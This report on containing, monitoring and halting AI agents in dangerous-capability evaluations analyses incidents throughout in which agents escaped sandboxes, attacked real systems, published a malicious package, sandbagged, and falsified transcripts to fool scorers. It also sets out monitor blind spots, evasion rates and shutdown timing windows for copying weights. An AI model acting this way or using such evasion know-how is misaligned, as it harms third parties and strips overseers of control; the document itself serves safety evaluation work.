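Anthropic obtained better evidence about cause by changing the instructions in one of its own incidents and replaying it. In the original incident, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the agent was still working. The agent searched for it and ended up attacking real systems. In the replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns (rounds of reasoning and action) of discovering that its target was gone. At a later point, when it was already considering whether the internet around it was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

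This experiment covered one model in one situation, but it suggests that an early and believable exit can prevent an accident. The exit also has to work. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer finish. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into someone else's system.

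Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before a run that the task is solvable in principle. That is sensible, but in both incidents the task became impossible after the run started, so evaluators should also check the target during the run and end the test automatically if the target fails.

An exit makes measurement less reliable. A model might abandon a task it could have solved, or use the exit to hide an ability. Evaluators can reduce the problem by counting exits separately from failures and repeating those runs.

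Making the task solvable does not remove the risk either. In some of UK AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to wrongly believe that they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But UK AISI found that agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had the instructions needed for the intended solution. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions were not necessary for the task.

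A self-exfiltration test asks the agent to get past a barrier that evaluators hope is sound, and if it is sound, the task is impossible. In its container benchmark, UK AISI avoids this problem by planting a known weakness in the inner of two sandboxes. The agent then has a legitimate way to succeed, and evaluators can run the solution beforehand. Such a test shows only whether the agent can find the kinds of weakness that evaluators already know about. When evaluators test a barrier with no planted weakness, they should tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable.

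### How to word the limits

Anthropic tells its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the claim is false but the instruction still applies.

A false claim can also make real targets look simulated. An agent that is told it has no internet access may then reach a working website. If it trusts its instructions, it concludes that the website is simulated and that attacking it will hurt nobody.

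Claude Mythos 5 reasoned similarly before it published its malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic reports that the model took genuine security certificates, and even the 2026 date on the systems it reached, as signs that the environment was staged. Anthropic also found that fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the results from that run to be from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

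The false claim cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic made the same claim to all four models in its incidents, but Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic tested this by replaying part of the Opus 4.7 incident with extra clues:

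| What Anthropic added | How often the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behavior, but a clear prohibition stopped it. Evaluators should therefore not rely on an agent to infer its limits from how realistic a system looks.

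A prohibition can lose its effect as the run continues. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start would have been a long way back. These replays began after the model had already gone wrong, and a rule given at the start might hold better. Even so, evaluators could easily have the testing software repeat the scope throughout a run.

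Anthropic asks that every prompt name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. For a replication test, the prompt might name two machines, allow the agent to copy one dummy file between them, and forbid contact with anything else. The ban on all other contact, which UK AISI's July prompt lacked, matters because evaluators cannot list every system an agent might find.

The names used in a task also need checking. Willison reproduces a diagram from UK AISI's technical report showing that the agent searched for words related to the exercise and found a real software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task. Evaluators can check beforehand for such matches and for real websites that share a fictional target's name. They could also use web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, but this would make it easier for a model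 to recognise the exercise.

Clear limits also make the results easier to interpret. Crossing a boundary after a plain instruction is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than crossing one after a false claim about the environment, which leaves evaluators to work out whether the agent was confused or reckless.

### Do production instructions help?

Companies run their released models in a production harness with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. OpenAI uses shorter, more general system prompts when it evaluates research models. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, switching to the production system prompt and harness could reduce these attacks to less than 1% of their previous rate.

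That is a large effect, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result does not show how much came from the wording. OpenAI's report also attributes the production setup to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. The figure is also relative, so if agents had attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs before, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 20 attacks in 10,000 runs.

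An agent can try its hardest to copy a file between two test machines while following an instruction to leave all other systems alone. Evaluators might object to production instructions because they would hide what a model can do, and because whoever ran an escaped copy could leave them out. This is a good reason not to tell the model to refuse the task, but a much weaker reason to omit limits on where it may act.

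### What a sealed test can hide

Sealing a test reduces the danger from a capable agent, but it can make the agent look less capable. An agent may fail because it lacks a software package or a manual that any real attacker could download. UK AISI gave its agents internet access partly for this reason. If a developer mistakes a lack of tools for a lack of ability, it may release the model with too little protection.

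Replication depends on the outside world more than most abilities do. A sealed sandbox excludes the companies that rent out computing power and the people who would try to remove a copy.

Sealing a test can also make tasks impossible, such as the spreadsheet task that led one of OpenAI's agents to try the package store in May. OpenAI found that, in training, its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Evaluators who close a connection therefore need to rewrite every task that depended on it.

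Open access has revealed behaviour that earlier tests missed. UK AISI says its July test was the first time it had seen deception and autonomous action this clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Researchers later reproduced much of that behaviour in simulation, but by then they knew what to look for, and a simulation contains only the situations its designers think of.

These losses don't justify open access for a replication test, because an agent that succeeded could leave working copies on the machines of people who never agreed to take part. In July Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against this kind of risk. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running cybersecurity tests securely.

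### When a model recognises the test

A model may also infer from artificial surroundings that it is being tested. METR (2026) calls this evaluation awareness in its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It can distort results, because a model may behave better if it expects people to read the record, or more recklessly if it thinks nothing around it is real. It may also hide an ability, as some models did when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

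Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence that a model's answers depend on who it is told will read them. At points during the PyPI incident, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect small, and the experiments measured what the model acknowledged rather than how it acted. Still, the result suggests that evaluators should not take a model's account of its beliefs at face value.

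There is also evidence of recklessness. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 treated something as fake in every run where it caused severe harm. In about three-quarters of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The environment really was simulated, which limits what this shows about real targets. Anthropic adds that many of its training tasks are simulations, which may incline models to assume they are in one when unsure.

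The most dangerous distortion in a replication test is a model hiding its ability, because this makes the model look safer than it is. A more realistic test environment may help, but a model that expects any high score to bring restrictions still has a reason to hide what it can do. Evidence from ordinary use can fill part of the gap. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability. Such evidence arrives too late to guide a release decision. Ordinary users also rarely ask a model to replicate itself, so their experience is weak evidence of whether it could.

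### Substitutes for the open internet

A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now uses in training, can supply the manuals and reference pages that a sealed test lacks. Evaluators have to check that the copy contains everything the task needs, or they create another impossible task. Stored pages can test whether an agent can find and use information, but not whether it could open an account or rent a server, because the pages don't respond to anything the agent does.

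Simulated services do respond, so an agent can try to rent a simulated server or pay a simulated bill. The result depends on how strict the designers make them. Mythos 5 spent most of its PyPI run trying to get the accounts it needed, because several email providers and sign-up checks made this difficult. A simulation that gave out accounts freely would have made the model look more capable than it was, and one that always refused would not have shown that it could eventually succeed. Simulations can also contain signs that they aren't real. Anthropic mentions that some supposedly human messages in its simulations were written by a language model and read that way.

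Evaluators can instead permit a few narrow connections to real systems. UK AISI is building detailed network controls into its simulated networks, and says it has already used such controls in other evaluations. With these controls, an agent could download an approved tool but not message a stranger. This is more realistic than a stored copy, but any permitted connection may become a way out, as OpenAI's package store did. It also removes part of the problem a replicating model would face, because evaluators have already chosen which outside systems it can use.

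Component tasks are the easiest to run in a sealed test, but they leave out the outsiders who would block a replicating agent's accounts or shut down its machines.

Even when evaluators combine these substitutes, the length of the test remains a limit. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted less than two days, whereas a copy outside anyone's control would have to keep paying for computing power and avoiding removal for weeks or months. Evaluators can make simulated bills come due faster than real ones, but they cannot simulate everything that cloud companies, banks and security teams would do once they noticed the copy. When evaluators report that a model failed to replicate in a sealed test, they should also report which tools they withheld, which services they simulated and how long the agent had.

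## What must monitoring catch, and how fast must a test be stopped?

An agent may get out even if evaluators seal the sandbox and word the task carefully. They then have to notice and stop the run before it harms anyone. Whether they notice depends partly on the model's monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

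### What evaluators can watch

| What evaluators watch | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which systems the test contacts and how much data it sends | Misuse of a connection that the test is allowed to have |
| Host activity, meaning the programs, accounts and files on the test machines | New accounts, unexpected programs and changed settings | Anything the agent does on other machines, or hides after taking over this one |
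| The agent's actions, such as its commands | What the agent does at each step | A harmful plan made up of steps that look harmless |
| The agent's written reasoning | What the agent intends, often before it acts | Anything the model works out without writing it down |

Network monitoring works whether or not the model is honest. In July, UK AISI's staff learned of their incident from an alert about data leaving the network. Network monitoring is weakest where the test permits a connection. When OpenAI's agents used the package store to exchange messages, their traffic went to a service they were supposed to use.

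Records of host activity are useful only if the agent cannot change them. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as critical security infrastructure, and should treat everything the agent writes as untrusted. In July, OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for a security monitoring tool. Rein adds that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence.

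A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a plan spread over many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where each step could look acceptable, but OpenAI would not have approved the outcome. The company responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

A model's written reasoning often explains an action that would otherwise be ambiguous, such as a scan of the network. But relying on it is risky. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

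OpenAI also runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The detectors don't depend on what the model writes, but they need access to its internal activity, which an outside evaluator who reaches the model through an interface normally doesn't have.

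### Reviewing, alerting and blocking

A monitor can examine a run after it ends, raise an alert while it continues, or check each action before it takes effect.

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Later review can find faults in a test's setup, but it happens too late to prevent harm during the test. Sampling also misses rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of its 141,006 cybersecurity runs, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six runs in which its models reached real systems.

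An alert during a run lets staff intervene, but the agent keeps going until a person or an automated system stops it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for customers that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues, and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

Blocking is the only one of the three that can prevent harm from actions with immediate effects, such as sending a message to a stranger. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that checks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Each action has to wait for the check, so this kind of monitor must be fast.

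Blocking escape attempts is awkward in a self-exfiltration test, because the evaluators may have asked the agent to try to escape. If the classifier ended the run at the first attempt, there would be little to measure. Evaluators therefore need to give the monitor the scope of the test. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to do this, and to have the monitor end the run and alert a person if the agent goes beyond that scope. With one sandbox inside another, a simple rule could let the agent attack the inner sandbox but end the run at any attempt on the outer one.

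Automatic stops will also end some harmless runs. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous run but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would have raised about 141 false alarms and six real ones, so about 96% of the alerts would have been false. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some real automated warnings about faulty training tasks, and those tasks then stayed in use longer than they should have.

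False alarms matter less in replication tests because evaluators do fewer runs. At the same error rate, a series of 300 harmless runs would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Evaluators can therefore stop the test and investigate whenever an alarm goes off.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It was working on a research task and was supposed to be offline. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives these times:

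| Time after first successful contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledged the alert |
| About 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff ended the run by hand |

OpenAI's own incident report matches this timeline. In a passage that Rein links to, the company wrote that its monitor flagged the behaviour "within 15 minutes" and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It added that the run "was killed 2.5 hours later", which could mean after the alert or after the review began, a difference of three minutes.

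Detection worked well, and a person responded almost immediately. But the automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took more than two hours to end the run manually.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company planned to resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. Instead of continuing to train the model involved, it planned to start a new run with further work on alignment. The pause lasted until 1 October. During it, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

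This was a costly response to an agent asking a chatbot some questions, but it was reasonable because the same shutdown could have failed when an agent was doing something much worse.

### Why the slowest step matters most

After an agent crosses a boundary, the time it remains active has three parts:

**total response time = detection + decision + shutdown**

Detection lasts from the first forbidden action until an alert reaches a person or program that can respond. The decision then lasts until a person or an automatic rule orders a stop, and shutdown lasts until the agent can no longer act.

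In September, detection took about 12 minutes, while the decision and shutdown together took about 150. Instant detection would have cut the total by 7%, from 162 minutes to 150. If the automatic stop had worked as soon as the alert came, the total would have been little more than 12 minutes.

UK AISI had the opposite problem in July. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. A monitor built for the test might have saved days, far more than a faster shutdown could have.

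OpenAI set targets for the first two parts in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place. On 27 June, by contrast, staff saw a warning and let the test continue. If the September alert had the highest priority, as unexpected internet access surely should, OpenAI did not meet the new standard. Staff should have paused the run within about half an hour of the alert, but it continued for another two hours.

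In November OpenAI introduced a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system covers every research workload in which a model produces output, including evaluations.

Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a test even if the researcher's program has no shutdown mechanism. That infrastructure checks whether each job has permission to continue and stores the answer briefly, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, 日本時事新聞 reports. If Control Room fails, output also stops. This improves on Xerox's stop message for its worm, which worked only if the network could deliver it.

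If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes and shutdown takes 35 seconds, the agent remains active for just over an hour after the monitor detects the problem. The shutdown accounts for about 1% of that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but faster alerts and decisions would save much more time.

OpenAI already stops work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, and the system also pages security staff. An automatic stop failed in September, so OpenAI needs to test its stop regularly by triggering it deliberately. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a similar safeguard, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and to check regularly that it works.

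Deciding to stop a test can take a long time even if the technology works, especially when nobody on duty has clear authority to order a stop. Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators avoid some of this delay by requiring the monitor to end a run that exceeds its scope, but they set no time limit for doing so.

UK AISI promised after its July incident to monitor evaluations as they run. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute now does so. The institute had paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests while it made this and other changes, and it resumed most of its evaluation activity that week.

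### How fast is fast enough?

Evaluators need to stop the agent before it can finish doing serious harm, so the time they have depends on what it could do.

At 100 megabits per second, the 119-gigabyte weights file mentioned earlier would take about 2 hours 39 minutes to copy out. OpenAI's total response time in September was slightly longer, so a response that slow would not have stopped such a transfer. The agent in that incident had only limited access, and the accounts of it do not mention any attempt to take weights.

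Inside a data centre, a connection might be a hundred times faster, and the same file would take about 95 seconds. If shutdown takes 35 seconds, detection and the decision to stop the test must together take less than a minute. That leaves almost no time for a person to investigate, so the stop has to be automatic.

Evaluators can also limit the connection speed to suit their response time. If they may need an hour to stop a run, a 119-gigabyte file must take longer than an hour to transfer, so the connection must be slower than about 264 megabits per second. A tenfold safety margin would lower that to about 26. The limit must apply to all routes out of the test combined, and the agent must not be able to change it.

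Limiting data transfer speed does little to prevent harm that requires only a small file. Fifteen systems ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. A response that took the full time allowed by OpenAI's targets would have come no sooner than PyPI's. To prevent actions like this, evaluators have to close the connection or block the action beforehand.

Some escapes give more warning. OpenAI reports that in one of its internal evaluations, an agent spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox before it got out and posted its results publicly. An alert triggered only by a breach would have come after that hour, so evaluators should also set alerts for attempts on the outer boundary.

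### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers and evaluators now commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's researchers found in December that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

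Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their working. According to the institute's figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. An agent that can do more planning this way leaves less for a monitor to read.

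Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured what models can do when instructed, and the institute gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without raising an alarm in about 16% of all runs. For a replication test, 45% is the more relevant figure, because evaluators often choose a version of the model that is less likely to refuse.

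The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. This suggests that a stronger sandbox also makes monitoring more effective, because an agent has to do more to escape and the monitor is more likely to notice. The monitor in this test was at a disadvantage because it could not read the agent's reasoning, as many real monitors can.

In the spring, METR argued that current models could not easily get past monitors because they had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The December results weaken that argument. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, so good behaviour in a monitored test is weak evidence of good behaviour in an unmonitored one.

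Training can make the problem worse. Anthropic tries not to train on models' written reasoning, because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is thinking, but it found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of runs. When the company added a version of its blocking classifier to training, it modified the classifier to give models less incentive to evade it. Evaluators can reduce the same risk by excluding records of monitored tests and the monitor's verdicts from later training.

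It is also hard to tell how well a monitor handles behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI reported in July that it had tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But the company had designed the safeguards after seeing those failures, and it acknowledges that a replayed model does not always repeat what it did originally. The quick detection on 20 September is better evidence because nobody had staged the incident, but it is only one case.

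### What monitoring and shutdown cannot do

If a test has an open connection to the internet, preventing harm depends on the alert, the decision to stop and the shutdown all working in time. In September, the alert worked but the shutdown did not. If the connection is closed, the agent first has to find a way through, and monitoring may detect the attempt. Monitoring is therefore valuable alongside isolation but a poor substitute for it. OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face that isolation alone may not contain a capable model, and it now uses both isolation and monitoring during research.

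Stopping a run also does not undo what the agent has already done. When OpenAI's agent got out of its sandbox and posted its results publicly, the company quickly closed the entry, but several people had already seen it, and they used the agent's method in their own work. This did little harm because the method was for training a small language model. OpenAI could not have recalled a copy of a model's weights either.

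Control Room can stop only the models that OpenAI runs in its research systems. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across many data centres, some of which their developer may not control. A copy on a stranger's machine would be even harder to stop, because it would keep running without requesting permission from the developer's servers.

In a full replication test, cutting off the original model does not stop any copy running on the target machine. Evaluators therefore need a separate way to cut that machine's power and network connection, and they should try it before the test begins. This cutoff helps only while every copy is still on a machine they control.

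## Who should approve, inspect and investigate these tests?

The team running a test is badly placed to judge whether the preparations are good enough, because it wants the result, often before a release, and may have built the sandbox itself. The same conflict of interest arises when staff respond to an alert, restart a paused test or explain an accident.

### Who approves a test

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advice can range from approving a release to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

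These are mainly decisions about releasing a model. The framework's main requirements don't cover tests of a model's capabilities unless OpenAI has rated the model Critical.

The board's committee is further from the research teams and may have more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions and can halt a model's release. But the committee can use these powers only if it hears about a problem in time, and in early July even the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that OpenAI's agents had a message board.

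Safety staff know more about the tests but are less independent of research. By July OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Safety staff can be just as careful under this arrangement, but if they disagree with researchers about a test, the dispute goes to an executive whose main job is research.

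Anthropic and Google also keep these decisions inside the company. None of the three companies' frameworks clearly requires anyone to approve a replication test before it starts, the way an institutional biosafety committee would approve a risky experiment.

### What a safety case must contain

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 come closer to this. OpenAI wants documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and wrote that this should ideally amount to a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that they can also inform decisions about using a model internally.

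A safety case requires the people who want to go ahead with an activity to show why it is safe enough. It isn't sufficient that nobody has found a problem.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the document must cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training:** how the company finds and repairs faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
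- **Containment:** how several layers of protection secure the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, and how staff keep testing them for weaknesses.
- **Monitoring:** how the company catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and how quickly staff must respond to urgent alerts.

Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including research heads or vice presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case next, and each of them can veto the run.

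Suppose evaluators wrote a safety case for a full replication attempt. Their main claim might be that no agent can leave a working copy of itself on a machine the evaluators don't control. They could support it with a connection check from the morning of the test, a record of a similar model's attempts to leave the sandbox, and a timed drill in which staff cut the target machine's power. Whoever writes the dissenting report might reply that the earlier model was weaker, or that the drill took place in office hours while the test would run overnight. The evaluators could easily repeat the drill at night, but they might not yet have an answer to the objection about the weaker model.

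OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of gap is a general problem. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft maker can often use the service records of similar parts, but evidence about an earlier model may be of little use in predicting what a stronger one will do. Reviewers therefore need to be willing to reject a safety case because the evidence does not exist, even if its authors have done everything they could.

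The individual vetoes are the best part of the system, because research leaders cannot outvote a head of safety who is worried. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and its safety teams answer to research leadership. The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. That gives leaders a reason to be careful, but it may also tempt them to play down an incident.

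The approval process covers training runs but not capability tests. OpenAI could extend it to replication tests without much redesign, because these tests need the same kinds of evidence about containment and monitoring. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

### Who checks that the containment works

The organisation that built the containment usually also checks it. OpenAI used its own models to attack its new research environment, and Anthropic asks outside evaluators to test their own sandboxes. These checks are useful, but people who share the builder's assumptions can easily miss what the builder missed.

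Under OpenAI's September guidelines, auditors would get enough access to verify the claims in a safety case, and internal oversight bodies such as the board's committee could read the documents. The outlet that published 卜's report ran a headline on 23 September about OpenAI allowing outside organisations to assess safety while a model is in training or development.

During METR's work at Anthropic in the spring, a researcher defeated the company's monitors with modest effort, which shows why outside inspection is worthwhile. An inspector with similar access could try to breach a replication test's containment before the evaluators put a capable agent inside it.

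Simpler checks don't need a specialist. Somebody from another team can confirm that the sandbox has no internet connection, set off the alarm and make sure that the shutdown works. In Irregular's tests, checking the internet connection would probably have been enough.

### Who can stop a test, and who can restart it

Stopping a test should take less authority than starting one, because an unnecessary pause does far less harm than an escape. OpenAI follows this principle in its August rules by expecting staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

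The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the run of 20 September, because a staff member acknowledged the alert within about three minutes and the run continued for more than two hours. Since acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it, the countdown to an automatic pause should continue until the teams have resolved the problem or stopped the run.

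The decision to restart needs more scrutiny, because by then staff have lost time and usually want to believe their repair worked. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after staff had rebuilt the package store without understanding how agents had been using it, and agents soon reached the internet again.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new environment first. In mid-August, the largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

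Another restart that summer depended on evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. It turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

Both restarts were better than the one on 7 July because OpenAI learned what had gone wrong before restarting. But OpenAI judged its own evidence, and its August account doesn't identify who made the final decision about each workload.

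Under the September guidelines, a newly discovered weakness that could invalidate a safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected training run. It would make sense to require the original reviewers to accept a revised case before anyone restarts the work. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in July, staff would have had to explain how somebody gained control of the package store as well as replace it.

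### Who is responsible when an outside evaluator runs the test

When an outside evaluator runs a test, the developer usually controls the model and the evaluator controls the sandbox. The developer can stop the agent by cutting off access to the model, and the evaluator can stop it by shutting down the machines. But each may assume that the other has checked the connections. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the test machines were online.

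In September, Anthropic described its practices for these tests as requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic can enforce them by refusing to supply the model, but they are not law. How well they work depends on whether Anthropic checks a partner's environment before granting access and withdraws access if the partner fails to meet the requirements.

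Refusing access is also an awkward way to enforce safety rules on a body such as UK AISI. A developer that thinks the institute's sandbox is too weak may be right to withhold its model, but it then avoids an independent test. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could raise the same objection.

The two organisations could settle most of this in a written plan before the test. It would make one organisation responsible for each control, though the other would still have a duty to ask for evidence that the control works. Alerts would go to both. Either organisation could stop the test alone, but both would have to agree to restart it.

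### What METR's terms at OpenAI allowed and prevented

After an accident, the developer has most of the evidence and the strongest interest in how people interpret it. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said in July that outside advisers were helping it review the Hugging Face incident and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI wrote the resulting technical report itself.

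It also invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues published the terms along with their findings:

| Term | What it allowed | What it limited or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August | Questions to staff, new experiments and two return visits to fill gaps in the data | People had no time to read most of the records themselves |
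| No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | Fast analysis of a very large set of records, without a fee | The investigators relied on the company's own models to study its accident |
| More than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | A direct look at what agents did and the reasons they gave | The data still missed a small part of the activity |
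| OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | The investigators could see material that the company would not publish | They could print only 30 direct excerpts of reasoning, although their private report had over 100 |
| The scope left out the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs | Close attention to the attack on Hugging Face | The investigators could not judge how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its repairs would work |

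OpenAI's right to redact did less harm than the limits on scope, because the investigators could warn readers about redactions. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The limits on scope left OpenAI as the main source on its own decisions, including the one on 27 June to let the test continue. The investigators also could not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, because they did not see it before publication.

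METR took no fee, but it still had a reason to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and that this affected some of their judgements while drafting and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but any investigator who needs a developer's invitation will face the same pressure.

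The evidence can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, to fool the test's automatic scorer. AI reviewers can be misled too. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's September guidelines call for storing records of training, evaluations and internal use in a form that nobody can alter, which would help against falsified transcripts but would not keep AI reviewers from being misled.

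Anthropic has given METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. Even preparing for the investigation was useful, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

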